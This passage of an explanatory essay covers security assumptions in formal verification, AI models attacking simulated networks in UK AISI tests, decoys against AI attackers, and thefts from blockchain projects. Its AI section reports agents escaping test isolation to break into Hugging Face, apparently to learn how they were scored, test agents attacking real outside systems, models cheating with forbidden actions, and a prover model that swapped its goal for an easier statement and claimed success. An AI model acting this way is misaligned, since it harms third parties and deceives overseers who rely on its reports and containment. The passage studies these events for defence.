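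The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains one in detail. ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on secret keys, is meant to resist quantum computers. It compresses numbers before sending them and expands them afterwards, and both steps involve division. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a programmer adds half the divisor first. Compression divides by 3,329, so the right number to add is 1,664. Expansion divides by a power of two, but the specification adds 1,664 there too. When the divisor is 2, the specification therefore turns 0 into 832.

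The running program used the right number, so this mistake harmed nobody directly. Checking the proof that the program matched the specification would have revealed it, but Cryspen's build system accepted the proof without checking it. In another file, a proof included the claim that certain values fit into a single binary digit, although they can be as large as 4,095. The checker would have rejected this proof too, but the default settings skipped slow proofs, and Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified.

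On the day Symbolic Software published this, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in Cryspen's verified code. That claim is defensible in a narrow sense, since the running code was right in these examples. A customer who relied on the word "verified", though, was relying on checks that nobody had run. Kobeissi is not a neutral critic, because his firm publishes a rival to one of the libraries, but anyone can check the number against the standard.

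Bhargavan's own history of an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use, is more favourable to proofs. The library has about 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code. If the proofs had not prevented bugs, one would expect most of the bugs to be in the generated code.

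Gaps can also arise when a tool translates a program into a form that engineers can prove things about. Kobeissi's *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) examines the translator that Cryspen uses for Rust code, which lets a programmer state an assumption that the checker then accepts as true. Kobeissi wrote a function that sets a bit to 1, followed by an assumption that the same bit is 0. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the checker accepted everything he claimed about the function after that point. He wrote this code to show the danger and did not find it in a published library. He also confirmed that the translator supports real proofs for simple functions with a fixed number of steps and a precise specification.

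### Buterin's list

In *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin (2026) argues for using far more proofs, especially for the parts of Ethereum that must be correct, but he also lists ways they can fail. Developers may verify only the easy part of a system, and attackers then find a hole in the rest. Developers may also omit an important property or state it wrongly. Even when a proof describes the software accurately, the machine running it may leak secrets in a way the proof doesn't cover.

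His oldest example, which involves no software, is an encryption method that the computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed in 1979. The public key is the product of two secret prime numbers. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by the public key. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages could also find the two primes, which mathematicians believe is extremely hard. Ronald Rivest, another cryptographer, soon pointed out that an attacker could therefore find the primes by getting the key's owner to decrypt a few chosen messages.

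Suppose the key is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the owner the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave that remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and so can break the key. The answer 32 also reveals a factor, but 10 and 67 do not, so each attempt succeeds about half the time. The proof was correct, and the attacker could use its method to break the key. It did not cover an opponent who could ask for decryptions, much as Needham and Schroeder had left out a dishonest user.

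Hardware leaks are harder to write into a specification. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is handling, and someone who measures it over enough encryptions can sometimes work out the key. To prove that a chip resists this, engineers need a model of what the attacker can measure. In one common model, the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in the circuit. But a real signal often depends on both the old and the new value at a point, so a single measurement can reveal two secrets. A proof based on one secret per measurement therefore overstates the chip's security.

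Buterin concludes that no proof can show that software does what people want, because nobody can write down everything they want. He sees tests, proofs, and programming languages that reject certain mistakes as ways to state the same intention more than once and have a computer check that the statements agree. The bank's second requirement, that the total never changes, is one such restatement. The check can't catch a mistake that all the statements share. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes independently, and Buterin accepts that ten provably equivalent programs for running Ethereum could all have the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's programs.

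### Proofs by the hundred

The effort that kept these methods rare is now falling fast. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) cites an informal estimate that a verified set of programs from Microsoft cost about ten times as much as ordinary software. Now AI models write many of the proofs. Buterin leaves one working for hours on a program and its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical arguments, and then reads only the final statement. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a developer who approves AI-written Lean proofs on a phone, making 200 to 600 changes a day. These are enthusiasts' reports, and a count of changes doesn't show how much they proved. But the same models should also make it less work to repair a proof after a change, which took the seL4 team a person-year for one feature.

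Proofs are unusually safe to get from an unreliable writer, because the checker rejects a bad argument whoever wrote it. The remaining danger is that the proof may establish the wrong statement. Buterin once asked a small model called Leanstral to prove something, and it replaced the statement with an easier one. In the bank example, a model that could not prove the rule for all accounts might add the word "different" to it and report success.

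A model that searches for anything the checker will accept is an optimizer in Yudkowsky's sense. If the assumptions contain a contradiction like the one Kobeissi planted, a careful engineer might never use it, but a search that tries thousands of routes could well find it, because a contradiction makes every proof easy. A project can guard against this by setting the statement to be proved and the permitted assumptions in advance, in a file the model can't change, and by running the full check on every proposed change. The full check matters most for slow proofs, because people are most tempted to skip those.

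Yoichi Hirai, who develops verified software for Ethereum, worries about the definitions. In the announcement of his talk *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (2026), he asks how anyone can know that what a machine has proved corresponds to reality. He first suggests writing programs in languages whose rules fit on a few pages, so that people can compare the rules with what they know. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism to the part that people still have to read.

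### Where the attacker has to go

If a team has proved its program correct, an attacker can't win with clever inputs alone. He has to make one of the assumptions false or find something the specification left out. How much the proof helps depends on how many assumptions it makes and how easily others can check them. Reviewers can read 340 lines of assembly code many times, but they can do little about the assumption that a chip leaks nothing through its timing or power use, except limit who can measure it.

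Formal verification suits projects without a central authority in one respect. Coral thought an adviser without a founder's standing would lose too many arguments, but a stranger with a proof doesn't need standing, because every member can run the checker. The members still have to agree on the specification, which neither the stranger nor the checker can settle for them. Cryspen's wrong rounding number stayed in a public file for about eighteen months before an outsider pointed it out.

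Publishing the assumptions also shows attackers where to look. Anyone who wants to steal secrets from a machine running seL4 can learn from the project's website that its proofs don't cover timing. But the machine's owner can read that too, and keep programs that handle secrets on a separate machine. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the kernel's researchers have evaluated ways to close timing channels and are working towards a proof for them.

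## AI systems as attackers in tests and incidents

The assumptions behind seL4's proofs are public, but finding one that is false on a particular machine takes skill and patience that, until recently, only people had. Odlyzko's case for living with insecure systems relied on attackers being human, since he expected them to make mistakes and need accomplices. AI models can now do much of the search for false assumptions. The most systematic evidence of how well they do it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

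### Three simulated networks

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that a model can attack without harming anyone. Attacking one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

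If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as six in ten versus three in ten about a quarter of the time. AISI's shorter tasks are better evidence of a trend. AISI estimates how long each would take an expert, and then the longest task a model can finish 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then improved faster than that trend. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so this set can't measure how much longer a task those models could finish.

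Both networks were easy targets in that nobody defended them and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. An American security company helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, helped to review the design. Zero Energy had stronger controls, and AISI deliberately planted no route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

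On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved it. The exact counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Reported | Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
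| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of the 11 that ran to the end |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automatic protection was running, but no security staff watched the network, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' defences because it did not work well in the simulation. The testers also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, but no login credentials.

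That mistake makes the result a worse measure of the models but a better illustration of Coral's argument. Specialists designed the network, other specialists reviewed it, and none of them knew of a way in. But their confidence depended partly on a mistaken belief about where a boundary was, and a persistent search was enough to find a way in without anyone tricking them.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

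The price of an attack matters as much as its success rate. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60. One reply to Mickens's joke about Mossad was that spies' techniques eventually reach criminals, and at $168 a run that could happen quickly. For now, companies put safeguards on the strongest models, but people can download other models and run them without any. In 2025 AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best ones by six to ten months on its attack tests, and the gap has since narrowed. However, AISI measured the narrower gap before Mythos Preview and does not expect the result to predict whether downloadable models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

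### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can also use AI to search for security flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to check its own code and found 271 flaws, some up to 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Mozilla's engineers fixed them and plan to have the system check all new code before it enters the browser.

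Many of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos found were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the official notice for the release credits Claude with only three of more than 40 numbered vulnerabilities. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271. But skilled people can miss a flaw for decades, as they did with a 27-year-old crash bug in OpenBSD.

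The biggest change was in how much work it took to check AI-written bug reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the reports of a few months earlier as mostly "unwanted slop". Each took seconds to generate, but a maintainer needed much longer to reject it. The newer system builds and runs a test to confirm that a flaw exists before reporting it.

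Repairing flaws is harder to automate than finding them. The AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition that ended in August 2025, scored automated systems on both. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. AISI used several models to search a copy of its own cloud platform for configuration mistakes, and over two weeks its staff found and fixed several real ones.

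This is penetrate and patch, the method that the US Air Force's panel rejected in 1972, done much faster. Whether the added speed makes it good enough depends on how much the attacker's search overlaps with the defender's. Suppose a browser had 300 flaws and its makers repaired 271. If an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each of the other 29, he will find at least one about 95% of the time. But if he uses the same model as the defender, he will probably miss many of the same flaws. The shared blind spots that make a majority vote unreliable help the defender here, at least until someone searches with a better model. A project that relies on this method has to search its code again whenever a stronger model appears, preferably before anyone else does.

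Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AI greatly shortens the time attackers need to work out a flaw from its patch. He also said that half of the flaws on an American government list of those already under attack remain unpatched two months after notification. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A language like Rust avoids this race for memory errors because its compiler rejects code that contains them.

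### Bait

In an interview sponsored by Horizon3, Antani's main claim was that powerful models still fall for simple traps such as decoys. A *decoy* is a fake file, password or server that no honest user has any reason to touch, so anyone who touches it sets off an alarm. He said AI attackers click on decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert humans.

His company's own white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives a lower figure. It summarises a study in which three Horizon3 researchers, Prinos, Brush and Denton, showed 21 AI models 174 descriptions of computer systems, such as file listings, some of which contained traps. On average, the models marked a trap as worth attacking 78.5% of the time. Only the four most easily baited models reached 92%, and the most resistant was at 61%. The 37% comes from an earlier study of 47 people, so the AI models were about twice as likely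 as those people to choose a trap, not two and a half times.

The models often recognised the traps, but when a model identified something as a trap in its written reasoning, it still marked that item for attack 73% of the time. People who saw decoys were 22% less likely to go after the real weaknesses, but the models were not distracted and went after them as well as the decoys.

If each decoy works independently, three would catch an attacker who takes 78.5% of decoys about 99% of the time, and one who takes 37% about 75% of the time. But the models were filling in a questionnaire, where marking a trap had no consequences. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model had one fixed prompt and a single turn, with no tools or memory. In a cloud simulation by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, decoys raised the alarm before the attack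 succeeded in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a break-in. hrbrmstr also points to a conflict between the two sets of tests. Warning a model that there might be decoys sharply reduced its success in Tracebit's simulation, whereas suspicion made little difference in Horizon3's study, and nobody has yet isolated the reason.

Tests by people who don't sell decoys suggest that these results depend on the attacker not knowing the signs of a decoy. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared AI attackers that differed only in their instructions. Those not briefed on the known signs identified 19% of the decoys, and those briefed identified 97%. The briefing is text, so any attacker can copy it once someone has written it.

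In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) compared decoys with ordinary repairs in a small experiment. He ran a small AI model 20 times against each of three versions of a fake records service. When the service leaked a working key, the model stole the records every time. When he closed the leak, it never did. It also never did when he replaced the real key with a fake one that raised an alarm, and the alarm cut the attacker off in 19 of those 20 sessions. So the repair accounted for all the prevention, and the decoy added a way to detect the attacker. In an earlier trial, when he left the leak open and put decoys beside it, the model ignored them and took the real key.

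Decoys have one of the virtues of deep security, since they can catch an intruder even if no one foresaw how he would get in. They rely only on the assumption that honest users never touch them. But in one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent that already had the right key used the fake one instead and lost its access. That assumption will become less reliable as more honest users let AI agents work for them.

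Some newer decoys depend on weaknesses specific to current models. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, designed traps that exploit models' biases and limited memory. Tracebit made a decoy containing a short text that triggers the attacking model's own safeguards, and SecurityBrief UK reports that this cut the share of runs ending in complete compromise from 36% to 1%. This defence works only while the attacker uses a model that has safeguards. Ordinary paranoia still works on many current systems, so decoys are cheap enough to be worth adding, but they are a poor main defence because an attacker can switch models at any time.

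### Tests that reached real targets

People directed the first well-known attacks by AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic reported that state-sponsored Chinese hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). The safeguards had relied on each part of a harmful project looking harmful.

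In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as a sign that AI can carry out a whole attack alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. The assumptions that the agents could not leave the test and could not work together were both wrong.

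METR also found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. If so, the agents attacked Hugging Face's computers to get a better result, not to harm the company. Yudkowsky had warned against running a search that would hurt you if it found something. A hacking test is such a search, because the testers ask capable agents to look for ways through barriers while trusting that one particular barrier has none.

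Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The testers had assumed that everything the models could reach was part of the exercise.

AISI had an incident of its own in August, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used that access against real people and systems outside their task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that these agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had assumed that agents would stay within the task even when nothing forced them to. There was already evidence against this from tests, described in The Decoder's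 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in which all five models used shortcuts or forbidden actions.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its limits on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of them. It then ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so it no longer had to predict what an agent would do online. Zero Energy had a misconfiguration too, but with the internet off it only spoiled part of a measurement, whereas Anthropic's mistakes let its models reach three real organisations. The isolation can still fail, as the escape in July showed, but relying on it is a smaller and more testable assumption than relying on the agents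 to behave well.

### A door that belonged to someone else

Cathedral, a start-up that sells cybersecurity to the American government, tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages, but not Anthropic's source code, its models or customers' conversations with Claude.

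The failed assumption was that a connected product from an outside supplier would be about as hard to break into as Anthropic's own systems. Such a supplier is part of the attack surface. Inc. Russia quotes Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, as saying that the finding was serious and that connections to outside applications are a pressing problem for the whole industry.

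Anthropic disputes some of this. It says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. The two companies agree on what the agents did not reach. That limit fits the principle of least privilege, since a flaw in a sales tool does much less damage if the tool can reach only sales records. The protection was incomplete, though. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that the internal messages included discussions of Anthropic's advanced models.

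### Safety cases

These incidents have increased interest in making companies explain in advance why they believe a system is safe. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Britain has required one for every offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. OpenAI proposed safety cases for AI in September 2026.

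A safety case resembles the safety story that Coral asks Amber to write down, except that a company writes it to convince a regulator, while Amber writes hers to find out whether she believes it. An outside reader can catch assumptions the writer never noticed, as outsiders did with Cryspen's rounding number. But a company that needs approval also has a reason to present evidence selectively.

Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming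 such documents "risk cases".

Nancy Leveson, who had run the missile experiment with Knight, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, so engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. Coral's insistence on neutral statements guards against the same bias. For example, it replaces a hope, such as "the agents cannot leave the test environment", with a statement that a third person can check, such as "the machines running the agents have no network connection to anything else, and two people checked this on Monday".

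AI poses a further difficulty because a model, unlike the gas on an oil platform, can search for gaps in an operator's reasoning. Evidence about a model also goes out of date quickly. Suppose that in the autumn of 2026 a company had argued that its network was safe from AI attackers because no model could solve Zero Energy. AISI, which built the test, expected that to stay true for the rest of the year, but a model had solved it by 1 December. In Garrabrant's terms, an argument that depends on the attacker being weak is not robust to scaling up.

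Such an argument can still be useful if the company says in advance what would make it invalid. The company could write into its safety case that the case lapses as soon as any model completes a particular test, and that the system must then be shut down or isolated until somebody has written a new case. That would also answer part of Herley's complaint about security claims, because everyone would know what evidence would count against the safety case. But it works only if someone outside the company checks whether a model has completed the test and has the power to enforce the shutdown or isolation.

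## Attacks on open-source and blockchain projects

A regulator can order a company to shut down a system, but a decentralised project may have nobody to receive the order. Open-source and blockchain projects have faced this problem for years. Their code and transactions are public, so outsiders can study their failures in detail. For each failure, it is worth asking which assumption failed, whether anyone had reviewed the code, whether the attacker broke the defence or bypassed it, and who had the authority to respond.

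### The theft that Ethereum reversed

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. It ran on Ethereum as a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. In June an attacker took about a third of it. In simplified form, the contract paid a departing member in three steps:

1. Look up the member's balance.
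2. Send that amount.
3. Set the balance to zero.

The designers assumed that nothing else would happen between steps 2 and 3. But the recipient can also be a smart contract, which runs its own code when money arrives. The attacker's contract requested another withdrawal at that point, and because the balance had not yet changed, The DAO paid again. A member with 10 coins who does this 20 times withdraws 200. If the contract had set the balance to zero before sending the money, the second request would have paid nothing.

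A security company had reviewed the code, and programmers had publicly warned about this kind of flaw days before the theft. A founder of the company that wrote the contract had replied that the fund's money was not at risk.

The DAO's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the stolen ether for about a month, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. They first proposed that the network refuse any transaction involving the stolen ether. They dropped the idea after researchers noticed that operators would have to run each transaction to find out whether to reject it and would earn no fee for those they rejected, so anyone could have flooded the network with transactions without paying. In July, most operators instead adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which members could reclaim it.

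Opponents argued that a blockchain is only useful if nobody can rewrite it, and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. Their objection was serious, since a network that can reverse a theft can also reverse a payment that most of its users dislike. Supporters pointed to an informal poll in which about 87% of votes favoured the change, though the votes cast represented only about a twentieth of all ether. The episode also showed that Ethereum had an authority, namely enough operators willing to install the same update.

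### Three later thefts

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in ether in February 2025, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required approval from several people. The hackers got into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's web page, and altered the page. The signers saw a routine transfer while approving a command that gave the hackers control of the wallet. Bybit had the separate keys that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but all the signers relied on the same page to learn what they were signing.

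Some people asked Ethereum to reverse this theft too. Tim Beiko, who coordinates the developers' calls, explained that this would be much harder because the DAO's ether had sat still for a month, whereas Bybit's thieves could move theirs at once. Undoing their transactions would also have disrupted many other people's. Bybit, an ordinary company, borrowed money and covered its customers' losses.

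Balancer, a set of smart contracts for trading one token against another, lost more than $100 million on 3 November 2025. One of its calculations always rounded down. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, a comment in the code described the error as "expected to be minimal". It is minimal for ordinary amounts, since rounding 1,000,000.9 down to a whole number loses less than a millionth of it, but rounding 1.9 down to 1 loses 47%. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) explains that the lost precision distorted the price of shares in Balancer's pools, and attackers could profit by making many trades in one batch. A gain of 1% per trade, compounded, would double their money in about 70 trades.

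This was a harmless failure in Felten's sense, and the programmers had noticed it. They judged how much damage it would do in normal trading, but an attacker could choose the amounts. Auditors had also reviewed Balancer's code. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) discusses the company's own audits from 2021. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write that their auditing company, OpenZeppelin, had reviewed versions that predated the flaw. An audit covers the version that the auditors read, and users may not know whether the running code is the same.

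The authority to intervene varied from one network to another. According to the cryptocurrency news site AMBCrypto, Berachain, one of the smaller blockchains affected, changed its rules and recovered $12.8 million, and StakeWise, a project whose tokens were among those stolen, reclaimed $20 million. BlockSec later put the total recovered at about $45 million of the more than $125 million stolen.

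KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which people can move to other blockchains through a *bridge*. The bridge holds tokens on Ethereum and releases them when it receives a message that their owner has given them up on another blockchain. A contract on Ethereum can't read other blockchains, so it relies on outside verifiers to confirm these messages. KelpDAO's bridge, which used technology from a company called LayerZero, required confirmation from only one verifier. On 18 April 2026, an attacker who had compromised that verifier took 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million, in one transaction.

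The contracts had passed an audit, and the one that released the tokens worked as designed, according to Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. OpenZeppelin also found no bug in the code and attributed the failure to the way the bridge was set up. The companies involved disagree about who chose to rely on a single verifier, the setting that left the bridge vulnerable despite its audited code. KelpDAO said that a single verifier was LayerZero's default (The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*, 2026). LayerZero's investigation in May found that KelpDAO had reduced the number from two to one, and KelpDAO answered that LayerZero had approved the change (The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*).

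The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that a group of emergency signers froze KelpDAO's main contracts about 46 minutes after the theft, blocking two further attempts. Such a group is a small central authority, and thieves could steal its keys too. But if the keys can only freeze the contracts, a thief could use them to cause a delay but not to take the money.

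| Case | Approximate loss | Assumption that failed | Had anyone reviewed the code? | Broken or bypassed? | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | $50 million | Nothing happens between paying and updating the balance | Yes, and experts had warned of the flaw | Broken | Ethereum's operators, by changing the rules |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | The screen shows what the signers are approving | Yes, the wallet contract | Bypassed | The company |
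| Balancer, 2025 | $100–128 million | Rounding errors stay small | Yes, though partly in earlier versions | Broken | Some smaller networks and token issuers |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | $292 million | The only verifier tells the truth | Yes | Bypassed | Emergency signers, after the first theft |

### Stolen keys and faulty code

In the two largest of these thefts, the attackers never had to find a flaw in the smart contract. Yearly totals follow the same pattern. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that attacks on what surrounds the code, such as stolen keys and compromised web pages, accounted for nearly 60% of the money stolen in 2023, nearly 70% in 2024 and about 76% in 2025. Faulty code accounted for about 12% in 2025, or $350 million out of $2.9 billion.

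One theft can dominate a year's figures. Excluding the Bybit theft, the 2025 share for attacks on keys and other surroundings falls to roughly half, and the share for faulty code rises to about a quarter. Classifying thefts also takes judgement. A theft from a project with a single verifier could count as a stolen key or as a bad design, since a better design would have survived the theft of one key. Still, a project that spends its whole security budget on its contracts is probably neglecting the larger risk.

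All four projects in the table had been audited, but audits may still reduce the risk of theft. Suppose that 90% of large projects pay for audits and that an audit halves the chance of a theft. If each unaudited project counts as one unit of risk, then in every 100 projects the 90 audited ones contribute 45 units and the other ten contribute 10, so about 82% of thefts would still hit audited projects. Measuring the value of audits would require data on projects that were not robbed, which post-mortems don't cover.

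Case reports are also written in hindsight, which makes the fatal assumption look more obvious than it was, and many of their writers have something to sell or a reputation to protect. The reports are much more useful for refuting claims than for estimating rates. The KelpDAO theft, for example, showed that a bridge can be unsafe even if its contracts are correct.

### Several programs for one network

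Attackers can exploit a blockchain's own software as well as the contracts on it. Ethereum protects itself against this mainly by having several teams write separate programs, called clients, to one public specification. Each operator runs two clients, one that carries out transactions and one that handles voting. Operators who have deposited ether as a stake vote on new blocks, the batches of transactions that make up the chain. Once votes representing two-thirds of the stake support part of the chain, that part becomes *final*, and nobody can reverse it without destroying a large share of the stake.

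The two-thirds threshold determines what a bug can do.

| Share of the stake running the faulty program | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | The others still hold more than two-thirds, so the chain goes on becoming final |
| Between one-third and two-thirds | Neither side has two-thirds, so nothing new becomes final |
| More than two-thirds | The faulty program can make an invalid chain final |

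If every program has less than a third of the stake, no single faulty one can stop or corrupt the chain, so operators don't have to guess which program has a bug. Ethereum's guide, *Client diversity*, recommends keeping every program that handles votes below a third, and gives a 2016 attack as an early example of the benefit. The attackers tricked Geth, then the dominant program, into performing a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other programs lacked the weakness and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed the problem.

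The guide adds that if operators spread themselves evenly across the programs, most of the programs are unlikely to share a fault. The rule depends on this assumption, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written programs gives reason to doubt it.

### A wrong address on the test network

On 24 February 2025 developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a test network whose coins have no real value. To recognise new deposits of stake, a program needs the address of the contract that receives them, and that address differs between networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) reports that the teams behind three of the five programs that process transactions had set the wrong address. Those three, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted a block that the other two, Erigon and Reth, correctly rejected.

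The three teams made the same kind of mistake because they worked from the same specification. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025) explains that the specification gave only the main network's address, and that nothing compared the settings of different programs. When Besu had no address for a test network, it used the main network's. Besu's team recommended that programs report an error early if a value is missing, a fail-safe default.

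Validators with most of the stake ran one of the three programs, so the invalid block collected most of the votes. The programs that handle voting treat the chain with the most votes as the right one. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes how this caused his team's program, Lighthouse, to get stuck on the invalid chain. The team had to add an option that let operators tell Lighthouse to ignore the block. Three days after the split, only about 10% of the stake was supporting the valid chain.

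Ethereum's safeguards then made recovery harder. To guard against cheating, the network fines operators whose votes contradict each other, so those who had voted for the bad chain in good faith could not simply switch. Developers asked operators to turn off the protection against contradictory votes and switch together on 28 February, but too few managed it. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) reports that the chain became final again only on 10 March, after two weeks of coordinating operators by hand. In the meantime, some machines needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Afterwards, so many operators were waiting to leave that developers moved testing to a new network.

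The mistake would not have had this effect on the main network, because the specification included that network's address. The test also revealed the fault before anyone lost real money. But it showed that separate teams can make the same mistake, and the main network might not be able to recover in the same way. On the developers' call that Galaxy describes, one participant said that people with real money at stake would never accept mass fines, and that users would consider a chain dead if it was not final for three weeks.

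Comparing the results of several programs can also help developers find mistakes before an attacker does. During the same week, a Pectra bug-finding competition received a report that Geth and Nethermind gave different results for a cryptographic calculation. Nethermind passed all three test cases and Geth passed only the first, according to *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025). The fault was found before it did any harm.

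### A fault in one program

The main network had its own accident on 4 December 2025, just after another upgrade. Prysm, a voting program that about 31% of the network used in October, became overloaded. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* explains that some machines that had fallen behind were sending votes that referred to an older block. To check each vote, Prysm rebuilt the chain's state at that block, and some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once.

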